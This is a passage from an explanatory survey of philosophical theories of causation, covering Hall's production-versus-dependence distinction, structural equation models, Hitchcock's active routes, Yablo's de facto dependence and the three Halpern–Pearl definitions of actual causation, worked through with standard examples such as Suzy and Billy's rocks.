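| Causation is transitive | False | True |
| Causation is local | False | True |
| Causation is intrinsic | False | True |

The two relations usually occur together, which would explain why nobody had noticed the difference, but in cases of redundancy and double prevention one can occur without the other. When both children throw rocks, Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering doesn't depend on it. In the double prevention case, the bombing depends on Billy's shot but isn't produced by it. Hall applies the same distinction to Bennett's rain, which saved the forest from burning in May. The June fire depends on the rain, because without it there would have been no forest left to burn, but the rain didn't help produce the fire.

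Hall defines production separately, for deterministic laws, leaving aside backward causation and causation across a gap in time. He calls a set of events at one moment sufficient for an effect if the effect would still have occurred had those been the only events at that moment. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In the simplest cases, there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at every moment leading up to the effect, and the events in these sets produce the effect, as long as the sets at different moments fit together properly.

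If Suzy throws alone, her rock's flight supplies these sets. When Billy throws too, there is more than one minimally sufficient set, so Hall uses the case where Suzy throws alone as a blueprint. Her throw and her rock's flight match the blueprint closely, so the throw is a producer. Billy's shot at Enemy does not produce the bombing. Suzy's flight would have been enough without the shot if nothing else had been happening, so the shot doesn't belong to any minimally sufficient set. But the definition seems to have the same trouble with the two officers as quasi-dependence does, because the sergeant's order matches a blueprint in which the major says nothing.

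Hall also argues that dependence and production matter for different purposes. Suppose all you want is for your team to win, and they will certainly win if you stay on the sidelines but probably lose if you play. You could help to produce a victory only by playing, but you should stay out, because your decision should be based on how the result depends on it. Production matters when we ask what makes an electron the same electron over time. Its earlier stages have to help produce the later ones, and it isn't enough for the earlier stages to prevent something that would have prevented the later ones.

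One objection is that two concepts of causation are unnecessary if one might do. Hall compares this to looking for lost keys in the bright, tidy part of a room, which is a sensible place to start but no evidence that the keys are there. This answers the general complaint, but the argument for two concepts also depends on all five principles being true in some sense, and someone who wants a single concept can reject some of them. Lewis gave up intrinsicness, and Beebee can say that production is causation and dependence is merely useful for explanation. Hall agrees that production seems more central, but thinks dependence is too important in explanation and decisions not to be called causation.

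De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, call Hall probably the most influential defender of the view that we have more than one concept of causation. But Hall concedes that the conflicts between the principles don't prove that they divide neatly into two groups. Others have objected that two concepts may be too few. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is such a thing as *the* causal relation and thinks philosophers should describe the many ways in which events can be connected. More recently, Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that no existing account fully reduces causation to something else, but that some help to distinguish useful concepts, such as direct, indirect and contributing causes. Some philosophers still seek a single analysis, and Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose one that they say handles preemption,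 switches and double prevention.

Hall describes a device that makes the line between production and dependence less clear. It fires only when it receives signals from both its inputs, so each input seems to help produce the firing. But inside the device, the second signal might only block something that would have blocked the first. Hall answers that whether the second input is a producer depends on how much detail we include in describing the device. This is a large concession, since the same connection can then count as production in a rough description and as double prevention in a finer one.

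Other cases fit neither concept. Suppose a second fighter is escorting Suzy and would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still doesn't produce it, but many of us would still want to give Billy some credit. If an invulnerable shield had been protecting Suzy instead, we would not. Hall tentatively suggests that we credit Billy because we hold fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire. If neither Billy nor the second escort had fired, Enemy would have shot Suzy down. A suitable fact to hold fixed is much harder to find in the shield case, because we would have to imagine that Billy doesn't fire and yet the shield never has to stop a missile.

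## How do structural equations find a cause that the but-for test misses?

Other writers had already been turning Hall's idea of holding a fact fixed into a general test. An effect that doesn't depend outright on its cause may still depend on it when we hold some other fact fixed as it actually was. The test needs a rule about which facts to hold fixed, and most of its defenders look for one in causal models. Sewall Wright drew graphs of causal relationships in the early 1920s, and economists added equations in the 1930s and 1940s, mainly to study type causation. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) applied these tools to philosophers' cases of token causation, in an account very similar to one Halpern and Pearl were developing.

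### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with a structural equation for each of them. The model takes some variables as given from outside, and their equations merely state their values. An assignment of values to these variables is a context. Each remaining equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual model of Suzy and Billy like this:

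| Variable | Equals 1 if | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| ST | Suzy throws | ST = 1 |
| BT | Billy throws | BT = 1 |
| SH | Suzy's rock hits the bottle | SH = ST |
| BH | Billy's rock hits the bottle | BH = BT and not SH |
| BS | the bottle shatters | BS = SH or BH |

Each variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and "and", "or" and "not" work as they do in logic. Both children throw, so SH is 1. Because Suzy's rock hits, BH is 0 and BS is 1.

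The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side sets the value of the left. SH = ST means that Suzy's rock would hit if she threw it and would not hit if she didn't. It does not mean that she would have thrown if her rock had somehow hit the bottle. The equation for BH stands for four counterfactuals, one for each combination of values of BT and SH.

The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears on the right-hand side of the second's equation. Here arrows run from ST to SH, from BT to BH, from SH to both BH and BS, and from BH to BS. The graph contains less information than the equations, since the arrow from SH to BH would look the same if Suzy's hit helped Billy's rock instead of depriving it of a target. None of the graphs in this section contains a loop, so each model's equations have exactly one solution.

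An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. We replace the variable's equation with that value, leave the other equations alone and solve again. If we set SH to 0, for example, ST is still 1, because no equation makes the throw depend on the hit. Interventions therefore exclude backtracking, and they closely resemble Lewis's small miracle, which changes an event without changing its past.

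### Holding Billy's miss fixed

For the but-for test, we set ST to 0. Then SH is 0, so nothing stops Billy's rock, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters. The table shows this result, followed by two tests that each hold another variable at its actual value.

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
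| Set BT to 0 and hold SH at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives. If we instead hold fixed that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and suppose that Billy didn't throw, the bottle still shatters. So the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, but not on Billy's, when we hold fixed what the other rock did.

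Halpern and Pearl's test doesn't require Suzy's throw to have made any difference to when or how the bottle shattered. In their example of a later effect, Joe can't drink his favourite chocolate cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night. He would have gone without it in exactly the same way if Billy alone had thrown. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause of his disappointment, whereas Paul's amendment to Lewis's theory relied on a difference in timing.

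The model must include the two hits as variables. If it had only Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the bottle shattering (BS), the equation would be BS = ST or BT. This treats the two throws alike, so no definition applied to it could single out Suzy's as the cause. Halpern and Pearl compare this with evidence in court. To show that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and another's didn't, a lawyer points to something that would have been different if the other bullet had killed the victim, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

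### Active routes

Hitchcock uses the graph to decide which variables to hold fixed. A route is a path from one variable to another that follows the arrows. To test a route, we hold fixed, at their actual values, any variables that lie on other routes between the same two ends but not on this one. The route is active if changing the variable at its start then changes the variable at its end. Hitchcock proposes that c is a cause of e if and only if an active route runs from a variable for c to a variable for e in an appropriate model. An appropriate model implies no false counterfactuals, does not treat overlapping events as cause and effect, and leaves out possibilities that we consider too remote.

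Two routes lead from Suzy's throw to the shattering. The first goes through SH alone. BH is not on this route, so we hold it at 0, and the route is active. The second goes through SH and then BH. It includes every variable in between, so we hold nothing fixed, and the route is inactive because the bottle would shatter even if she didn't throw. Her throw is a cause because one active route is enough. Billy's throw has only the route through BH, which is inactive because the bottle shatters whether or not he throws.

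The case of the two assassins is even easier. Let A be 1 if the first assassin shoots, P be 1 if her partner shoots, and D be 1 if the dictator dies. The equations are A = 1, P = not A, and D = A or P. Her partner did not shoot, so we hold P at 0. The dictator would then have lived if the first assassin hadn't shot, so her shot is a cause. We don't need to mention a bullet in mid-flight, so the result would be the same if the guns killed at a distance without bullets.

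These equations also fit Billy's shot at Enemy when a second escort is ready to fire, with the bombing in place of the death. We can then make Hall's suggestion precise by holding fixed that the second escort didn't fire. An invulnerable shield is different because it was there whatever Billy did. It is not on any route from his shot to the bombing, so there is nothing to hold fixed and his shot is not a cause.

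Since this method needs only one step, it removes Lewis's main reason for making causation transitive. Hitchcock adds a psychological argument. In the assassins' case, Lewis's chain requires us to imagine the bullet vanishing in mid-air while everything before it stays the same, which Hitchcock thinks only a trained philosopher would do. In the boulder case, the chain is obvious, because the hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and wouldn't have walked on without ducking. If chains of dependence guided our judgments, we would have to be noticing the obscure chain and missing the obvious one. This doesn't refute Lewis's definition, but it is much easier to believe that people reason about what would have happened if neither assassin had fired.

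Hitchcock argues that the rule isn't circular. It may seem that we must know that the first assassin's shot caused her partner to hold his fire before we can hold that fact fixed, but we only need to know how the variables depend on one another. Lewis's ban on backtracking doesn't exclude the unusual counterfactuals that the rule requires, in which we suppose the cause absent but hold one of its effects fixed. Hitchcock thinks philosophers had overlooked these counterfactuals. Nobody he asked had seen a philosopher's diagram in which one neuron was connected to another both directly and through a third.

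### Two rocks at the same instant

Suppose instead that both rocks hit the bottle simultaneously. Then BS = ST or BT is an adequate equation, and both throws have the value 1. The model has no variable between either throw and the shattering, so there is nothing to hold fixed. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of the throws had been missing, so neither throw is on an active route.

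Hitchcock therefore offers a weaker condition for anyone who thinks that both throws are causes. This condition lets us set any variables off the route to values they didn't actually have, provided that every later variable on the route keeps its actual value while the candidate cause is present. The route is weakly active if the effect depends on the cause under some permitted setting. We may set BT to 0, because Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle. The bottle then survives if she doesn't throw, so the route from her throw is weakly active, and so is the route from Billy's. Each shot by the firing squad also counts as a cause, as Schaffer's individualism requires.

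The condition on permitted settings keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause when his rock arrives late. If we could set SH to 0, the shattering would depend on his throw. But when Billy throws, setting SH to 0 changes BH from 0 to 1, because his rock then hits the bottle. BH is on the route from his throw to the shattering, so the setting is not permitted.

Hitchcock concedes that this condition is less intuitive and less well motivated than the original one. It no longer just holds fixed what happened, and it is harder to say why a fact about a different situation should determine what caused what in this one. The weaker condition also makes Billy's shot at Enemy a cause of the bombing when Suzy has her shield. Removing the shield changes nothing while Billy still shoots, and without the shield the bombing depends on his shot. Halpern and Pearl's definitions also allow variables to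 take values they didn't have, but under different restrictions.

### The boulder and the dog bite

Hitchcock uses active routes to explain why the first event in a chain of causes may not be a cause of the last. In McDermott's example, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on his right hand, so he pushes a detonator with his left hand and the bomb explodes. The natural model has one route, from the bite to the push to the explosion. The push has three values: no push, a push with the right hand, and a push with the left. The bite changes which hand he uses, but the explosion depends only on whether he pushes. The bomb would have exploded without the bite, and there is no other route to block, so the bite is not a cause. The same analysis applies to Ehring's purple flame if one variable covers no flame, a yellow flame and a purple flame.

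A model with separate variables for the two hands could give a different answer. If we take away the bite but hold fixed that the terrorist didn't push with his right hand, such a model could imply that he wouldn't have pushed with his left either. Hitchcock replies that this is false, or at best undetermined. The terrorist wanted the bomb to explode, so if he wasn't going to use his right hand, he would presumably have used his left.

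In the boulder example, two routes connect the boulder's fall to the hiker's survival, one direct and one through his ducking. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if he survives and walks on. The equations are F = 1, D = F, and S = D or not F. If we hold D at 1 to test the direct route from F to S, he survives whether or not the boulder falls. When we test the route through D, there is no other variable to hold fixed, and he again survives if the boulder doesn't fall. So neither route is active, and the fall is not a cause of his walking on, even though it causes him to duck and ducking causes him to survive.

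This result depends on which variables we include. There is a point on the boulder's path, perhaps a metre from the hiker's head, where it is too late for him to duck. Let B be 1 if the boulder reaches that point. The equations are now F = 1, D = F, B = F, and S = D or not B. To test the route through the duck, we hold B at 1 and set F to 0. Since the boulder never falls, he doesn't duck. But because we are holding B at 1, the boulder is still a metre from his head, and it kills him. The route is therefore active, and the boulder's fall apparently counts as a cause of his survival.

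Hitchcock gives two answers. The more modest one is to accept the surprising result. The reasoning is correct, but it requires us to imagine a boulder appearing in front of the hiker's head without having fallen, which is so bizarre that people understandably miss the active route. Hitchcock prefers the second answer, that the larger model is inappropriate because it includes a possibility too far-fetched to take seriously. We do take seriously the possibility that the boulder falls and the hiker fails to duck, because he might have been tired or looking the other way. The far-fetched possibility would become a real one if a hidden machine had been ready to launch a boulder at him. With the details suitably arranged, Hitchcock thinks we should then agree that the first boulder saved the hiker by making him duck in time.

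The machine example is good reason to think that our judgments follow the possibilities we take seriously. But on this answer, what the boulder caused depends partly on what we are willing to imagine. Halpern and Pearl's more formal remedy is to let a model forbid certain combinations of values. Twenty years after proposing his own solution, Hitchcock still described the dependence of verdicts on the choice of model as a recurring problem. Gallow, in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, instead develops a theory in which adding variables never forces us to withdraw a causal claim.

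### De facto dependence

Yablo (2002), in *De Facto Dependence*, reached a similar theory without equations. He describes Billy's miss as a "cause maker". It did nothing to break the glass, but it helped to make Suzy's throw the cause by leaving the breaking with no other source. When we imagine that Suzy didn't throw, we also imagine that Billy didn't miss, and this hides the breaking's dependence on her throw, so Yablo holds the miss fixed. In a companion paper, *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, he defines de facto dependence as dependence with the right things held fixed.

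Holding the wrong facts fixed produces spurious causes, as Hartry Field's example shows. Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's chair. She notices it and leaves before it explodes, and a few hours later a doctor finds her healthy. If we hold fixed that her chair exploded, then without Billy's planting the bomb she would have seen no bomb, stayed, and been injured. So her good medical report seems to depend on his planting it.

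Yablo's solution is to ask what the effect would have needed if the supposed cause had been absent. Without the bomb, the good report would still have needed Suzy to take her pills and the doctor's alarm clock to go off. With the bomb, it needs all of that plus a warning. The bomb both created the need for a warning and met it, so Yablo calls the need for the bomb artificial. By contrast, if Suzy hadn't thrown, the breaking would have needed Billy's throw, and her throw met that same need.

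In Yablo's full definition, a cause is an event on which the effect de facto depends. An effect de facto depends on an event if the effect needs the event when some actual fact is held fixed, and that fact is more natural than any fact that shows the need to be artificial.

This handles Jill's railway switch well. If we hold fixed that no train used the right track, the train's arrival needs her flip. But without the flip, the train would have needed to travel, say, a hundred yards along the right track, and with it, the train needs to travel a hundred yards along the left. The flip neither meets those needs nor removes them, so it isn't a cause. Now suppose that the right track was damaged and a crew was struggling to fix it in time. Because of the flip, the arrival would no longer have needed a last-minute repair, and the flip does seem to be a cause.

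Yablo also discusses the simultaneous rocks. For each throw, there is a fact that makes the breaking need that throw and makes its need for the other artificial. The two facts are equally natural. If "more natural" means strictly more natural, neither throw is a cause, but if a tie is enough, both are. Yablo suggests that people hesitate about such cases because they haven't settled what "more" means. Collins and colleagues thought a description of the ordinary concept should explain such hesitation rather than overrule it, and Yablo's suggestion does this.

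The theory can pick out Merlin as the cause even when he knows only one spell and can cast it only at noon. We hold fixed that nobody but Merlin cast the first spell of the day. Without his spell, there would then have been no spells that day, and the prince would have stayed a prince. But Yablo's choice of which facts to hold fixed depends on which are natural. It's hard to judge whether this one is, and he explicitly puts off saying what "natural" means. Hitchcock faces a similar difficulty in choosing variables, since he relies on judgments about which possibilities are too remote.

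James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) uses roughly the same test as Hitchcock for preemption but starts from different concerns. Hall (2006) explains in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* that Woodward thinks we have our causal concepts because we want to manipulate the world. He cares most about whether the relationship a structural equation describes would survive changes in the variables and their surroundings.

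Yablo thinks his theory stays closer than Lewis's chains of dependence to the original idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, argue that the counterfactual approach has moved step by step away from its core idea in response to counterexamples, and the accounts they discuss include Yablo's and Hitchcock's. Both are partly right, because Yablo restores a direct dependence between cause and effect, but only under a supposition that wasn't part of the original test.

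### Did Billy's rock miss, or was there nothing to hit?

Like Lewis's quasi-dependence, holding BH at 0 stops Billy's rock from hiding the connection between Suzy's throw and the shattering. Lewis looks at a comparison case where Billy is absent and asks what would have happened there if Suzy hadn't thrown. Hitchcock stays with the actual case, where Billy does throw, and asks what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's rock still hadn't hit.

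Hitchcock's account therefore doesn't require a process that could be duplicated elsewhere. This helps with double prevention, because a model can represent one billiard-ball collision as depending on the other even when nothing travels between them.

But Hall objects that holding BH = 0 fixed is ambiguous. Billy's rock actually fails to hit because the bottle is already in pieces when the rock arrives. In the test, Suzy hasn't thrown, so his rock is approaching an intact bottle and we have to make it fail to hit. If we copy the actual reason and suppose that the bottle is already broken, the bottle doesn't survive. If BH = 0 means instead that his rock is nowhere near the bottle, the bottle survives, but on that reading BH was not actually 0, because his rock did fly over the broken glass. Hall concludes that the standard equations for BH and BS cannot both be right.

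A defender can answer that BH = 0 means only that the rock doesn't hit the bottle, and that in the test someone might catch it. Halpern and Pearl describe a similar possibility for a house that burns down when the first of two approaching fires reaches it. Firefighters might have arrived after the first fire and before the second, in which case the house would have survived without the first fire. This reading of the supposition seems reasonable, but we are choosing the catch over the broken bottle, and Hall finds no principled way to make that kind of choice when he asks how Suzy's rock might fail to hit. The objection is most serious for someone who wants non-causal facts to settle which equations are correct.

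### What makes an equation true?

Hitchcock reads structural equations as summaries of the kind of counterfactuals that Lewis used. If those counterfactuals are true because of non-causal facts, then so are the equations, and active routes offer a way to define token causation in non-causal terms. Hitchcock claims only that this reduction succeeds if Lewis was right about counterfactuals.

Pearl, by contrast, treats the equations as basic. They represent the mechanisms of a system, and we work out counterfactuals from them. On this reading, SH = ST already describes how Suzy's throw affects her rock. A definition based on such equations identifies token causes only by relying on other causal facts.

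Whether we take causal mechanisms as basic matters a great deal for Lewis's wider philosophy. He held that the particular matters of fact in a world settle everything else about it, a thesis he called Humean supervenience. Causation seems to threaten this thesis because it appears to concern what would or must happen as well as what does. His analysis of counterfactuals in terms of similarity between worlds was meant to remove the threat, provided that the similarities didn't themselves involve causation. If we take causal mechanisms as basic, we can't remove the threat this way. *Metaphysically Reductive Causation* assumes a weaker form of reduction, on which what happens and the fundamental laws together fix which events cause which.

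Halpern and Pearl deny that their definition is circular, because they don't aim to reduce causation to anything else. They want to use general causal knowledge to answer questions about particular events. For example, we know lightning and arson can both start forest fires, and want to know whether arson started the fire of June 10, 2000. On their account, the equations contain the type causal knowledge, the context supplies the facts of the case, and the definition uses both to identify the token causes. This project is useful even if Lewis's fails, but it doesn't explain what makes the type claims true.

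It is also doubtful that the equations always express type claims. In his later chapter on Pearl, Hitchcock points out that we can write equations for a single episode. These equations describe the causal structure among individual events, but we need a further definition to identify the token causes. He concludes that token causation is a specialised concept built on a more basic causal structure. If he is right, failing to define token causation would leave most of our understanding of causation intact.

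Woodward also doubts that reduction is possible. He explains structural equations in terms of interventions, and interventions in causal terms, but accepts this circularity because the account is still informative. Hall thinks this gives up too soon. He builds on a proposal of Maudlin's and suggests that we take the complete physical state of the world at a time, change only the part that a variable describes, and use the fundamental laws to work out what happens next. We can then use the outcomes to determine which equations are correct. This method requires no miracles and no comparison between whole worlds, so it avoids the problem of Gretta's egg. However, it only covers what happens after the change, whereas Lewis wanted to allow for backward causation.

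Even if Hall's method gives every equation a non-causal basis, the choice of variables can still bring causation back in. Halpern and Pearl consider giving BS three values: the bottle doesn't shatter, it shatters as a result of Suzy's rock, or it shatters as a result of Billy's. This would give the right answer about Suzy, but they admit that it "borders on cheating", because "as a result of" already identifies the cause. Hitchcock later proposed that a model should include enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requirement would make a reductive definition circular if the essential structure is causal, as it presumably is.

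## What do the three Halpern–Pearl definitions say, and where do they disagree?

Hitchcock's weaker condition lets us suppose that a variable had a value it didn't actually have, as long as this leaves the route from cause to effect undisturbed. Halpern and Pearl's first two definitions also allow this, but with a different restriction. They published the original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, after Hopkins and Pearl had found a counterexample to the original. In 2015 Halpern proposed a modified definition that holds other variables fixed only at their actual values, so it needs no such restriction. All three definitions give the same result for Suzy and Billy, but they differ mainly in cases where each of several events would have been enough for the effect.

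### What the definitions share

Each definition makes causation relative to a causal model and a context. A candidate cause consists of one or more variables with particular values, such as ST = 1. The effect can be any combination of such facts, joined with "and", "or" and "not". If we write X = x for the candidate and φ for the effect, then X = x is a cause of φ if and only if:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both actually true;
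- AC2: φ depends on X under some permitted contingency; and
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant extras from a cause. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also satisfy the first two conditions, but AC3 stops the combination from counting as a cause.

A contingency is a supposition that some other variables have certain values, whatever their equations imply. It can't hold just any fact fixed, because then, as Halpern and Pearl point out, following Yablo, every event would be a cause of every other. Suppose a stranger sneezed on the day the bottle broke. It is then a fact that the stranger sneezed if and only if the bottle broke, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle wouldn't have broken without the sneeze. Yablo excludes such facts as unnatural. Halpern and Pearl don't need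 a standard of naturalness here, because their contingencies only assign values to variables.

Halpern and Pearl allow "or" in the effect, which lets them handle Bennett's example of the April rain that delayed a forest fire from May to June. Let F be 0 if the forest never burns, 1 if it burns in May and 2 if it burns in June. Without the rain, F would have been 1, so the rain is a cause of F = 2, the fire occurring in June. But the rain is not a cause of "F = 1 or F = 2", which means that there is a fire, because without the rain the forest would have burned in May. On Halpern and Pearl's account, then, people are right to refuse to say that the rain caused the fire, whereas Lewis had to explain their refusal away.

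### Three versions of AC2

To state AC2 exactly, we write [Y ← y] φ for "φ would be true if an intervention set Y to y". The first two definitions divide the model's variables, except the context variables, into two groups, Z and W, with the candidate cause X in Z. Informally, Z contains the variables that carry the cause's influence to the effect, and W contains the rest.

In the original definition, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2001, AC2 holds if there are such a division, new values x′ for X, and values w for W such that:

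- (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ; and
- (b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values that those variables actually had.

Clause (a) applies the but-for test in altered circumstances. With W set to w, changing the cause must remove the effect. Clause (b) checks that the alteration hasn't interfered with the process that actually led to the effect. With W set to w and the cause restored, the effect must occur, and it must still occur if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

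The updated definition keeps (a) and strengthens (b):

- (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

In other words, the effect must also survive if we make only some of the changes to W.

The modified definition replaces both clauses with one. AC2 holds if there are a set W of variables outside X and new values x′ for X such that:

- [X ← x′, W ← w*] not-φ, where w* stands for the values that the variables in W actually had.

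So we may freeze any variables at their actual values, then change the cause X and see whether the effect disappears. Clause (b) is unnecessary because if X and the frozen variables all have their actual values, nothing in the model has changed, and AC1 already guarantees that the effect occurs.

### Suzy and Billy, clause by clause

In the usual model, Suzy's rock hits exactly when she throws (SH = ST), Billy's hits exactly when he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit (BH = BT ∧ ¬SH), and the bottle shatters exactly when either rock hits (BS = SH ∨ BH). Both children throw, so Suzy's rock hits and Billy's doesn't.

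We can show that Suzy's throw is a cause under the first two definitions by supposing that Billy didn't throw. We put BT in W, set it to 0 and leave everything else in Z. Clause (a) holds because the bottle survives if neither child throws. Clause (b) holds because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle when she throws, whether or not Billy does, and returning SH to 1 or BH to 0 makes no difference. The modified definition doesn't let us suppose that Billy didn't throw, because he did. Instead we freeze BH at 0, as Hitchcock does, and the bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

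For Billy, we can reverse the roles and suppose that Suzy didn't throw. Clause (a) holds again, since the bottle survives if he doesn't throw either. Clause (b) requires the bottle to shatter if he does throw, even when we return any variable in Z to its actual value. The bottle does shatter if his rock hits, but BH was actually 0. If we return it to 0 while Suzy still hasn't thrown, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so (b) fails.

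No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause. His throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so BH must be in Z, free to respond to BT. The contingency must also prevent Suzy's rock from hitting, or the bottle would shatter whatever Billy did. Setting BH back to its actual value, 0, then always leaves the bottle intact, which violates clause (b). The updated definition also excludes his throw, because its clause (b) is stricter. The modified definition excludes it because Suzy's rock did hit, so the bottle shatters without Billy's throw whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

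Variables for whose rock hits may seem to build the answer into the model, so Halpern and Pearl give a second model without them. At each moment, a rock hits the bottle if someone has thrown one and the bottle is not already broken. The bottle is broken if it was broken a moment earlier or a rock hits it now. Suzy's throw belongs to the first moment and Billy's to the second. No rock hit the bottle at the second moment, and if we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Taking away Billy's throw changes nothing. The model still has to include the order of the throws, but that is part of the story and not a claim about causation.

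### A loaded gun that nobody fired

Hopkins and Pearl's counterexample to the original definition involves three men, A, B and C. A prisoner dies if B shoots him with a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads another gun and shoots him. In fact A loads the first gun but B never fires it, and C loads and fires the second. With a variable for each man's action and D for the death, the equation is D = (A and B) or C. C's shot caused the death, and A's loading didn't, since nobody fired the gun that A loaded.

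The original definition nevertheless counts A's loading as a cause, because we can put B and C in W and suppose that B shot and C didn't.

| Intervention | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 and C to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1, C to 0 and A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set only C to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row satisfies clause (a) and the second satisfies the original clause (b). The problem is that the contingency replaces the actual killing with a different one, in which B fires the gun that A loaded. The updated clause (b) rules this contingency out because it also requires the death to occur if we make only one of the two changes. In the last row, neither B nor C shoots, and the prisoner lives although A loaded the gun. The death depends on A's loading only if B shoots and C doesn't, so no other contingency will work, and the updated definition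 does not count the loading as a cause. The modified definition doesn't either, because C's shot kills the prisoner whatever A does.

Hitchcock's weaker condition has the same flaw as the original definition. It requires the variables after A on the route to D to keep their actual values while A loads the gun. D is the only such variable, and it keeps its value because the prisoner still dies, so the condition is met.

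Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, describe a real system with the same structure. At a lock in Utrecht, the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a "fish doorbell" when they see fish waiting to pass. The operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Suppose the electricity fails and the public miss the fish, but the operator doesn't. The original definition counts the public's failure as a cause of the lock's staying shut, just as it counts A's loading.

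It stops doing so if we add a variable for the failure of the whole alert, which requires both the public and the operator to fail. That variable was actually 0, and returning it to 0 makes clause (b) fail. Similarly, adding a variable for whether B fires a loaded gun would let the original definition give the right answer about the prisoner. So one could keep the original definition and attribute the error to the model. But the added variable contains no information about the case that the equations didn't already imply, and it would be better if the verdict didn't depend on it.

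### When either spark is enough

Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The equation is FF = L or MD, where FF stands for the forest fire, L for the lightning and MD for the dropped match.

The original and updated definitions count the lightning as a cause. If we put MD, the variable for the match, in W and set it to 0, the forest burns if and only if lightning strikes. Clause (b) still holds when we restore MD to its actual value. By the same argument, the match is also a cause.

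Under the modified definition, we can't test whether the lightning is a cause by supposing that the arsonist never dropped his match. The match would have burned the forest down without the lightning, and vice versa, so neither is a cause by itself. Removing both prevents the fire, and removing only one doesn't, so the pair is minimal and counts as a cause. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

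The same applies when a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Under the first two definitions, we can take any one voter and suppose that five of the others switched sides, making the result 6–5. That voter's choice then decides the result, so each of the eleven votes is a cause of the victory. The modified definition doesn't let us suppose that voters outside the proposed cause switched. A single vote is therefore not a cause, because the candidate would still win 10–1 without it. The candidate would also win 6–5 if five voters switched, but would lose 5–6 if six did, so any six votes together are a cause. This gives 462 causes, and each vote is part of 252 of them.

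If every vote counts as a cause, an 11–0 victory looks the same as a 6–5 one, where each of the six winning votes is a but-for cause. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a measure that he and Hana Chockler introduced to distinguish the two cases. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the effect depends on that event. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each winning voter has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 vote, k is 5 and each has responsibility 1/6. Blame also depends on what people know. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. Only the marksman with live bullets has any responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

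A variation on the voting example shows why clause (b) requires only the effect, and not the variables between cause and effect, to keep its actual value. Two people vote for a measure that needs one vote to pass, and a machine records the total. If the second person had voted against it, the total would have dropped from 2 to 1, but the measure would still have passed, so the first vote is a cause under the original and updated definitions. Hitchcock's weaker condition excludes this contingency because it changes the total, which lies on the path from the first vote to the result. Under his condition, neither vote is a cause, although both would be if the model left out the machine.

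### When the fire needs both

Now suppose the wood is so wet that the forest burns only if lightning strikes and the arsonist drops his match. The equation becomes FF = L and MD. If either had not happened, there would have been no fire, so each is a but-for cause and counts as a cause under all three definitions. AC3 excludes the pair as a further cause.

The first two definitions therefore name the same causes in both fires, while the modified definition distinguishes the two fires, which Halpern suggests may be an advantage. The terminology takes some getting used to, though. When the fire needed the match as well as the lightning, people might more naturally call the lightning "part of the cause", but under the modified definition it is a whole cause. The lightning is only part of a cause when it could have burned the forest by itself.

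In 2005, Halpern and Pearl instead treated the difference between such fires as a difference in explanation. In their version, two arsonists each drop a match. If either match was enough to start the fire, mentioning one match explains the fire reasonably well. If it took both, an investigator who heard about only one would keep asking questions.

The modified definition can also count the match and the lightning as separate causes if we add variables for how the fire started. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* uses one variable for a fire started by lightning alone, one for a fire started by a match alone, and one for a fire started by both. The first two were actually 0. If we hold both at 0 and take away either the lightning or the match, there is no fire.

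But if we add only the variable for a fire started by a match alone, the equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy, with the lightning in Suzy's place. All three definitions then count the lightning as a cause and the match as irrelevant. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that someone who includes only that variable presumably cares only about whether the fire was due to lightning. Yet whether the arsonist's match counts as a cause now depends on which variable we leave out, even though nothing about the arsonist or the forest has changed.

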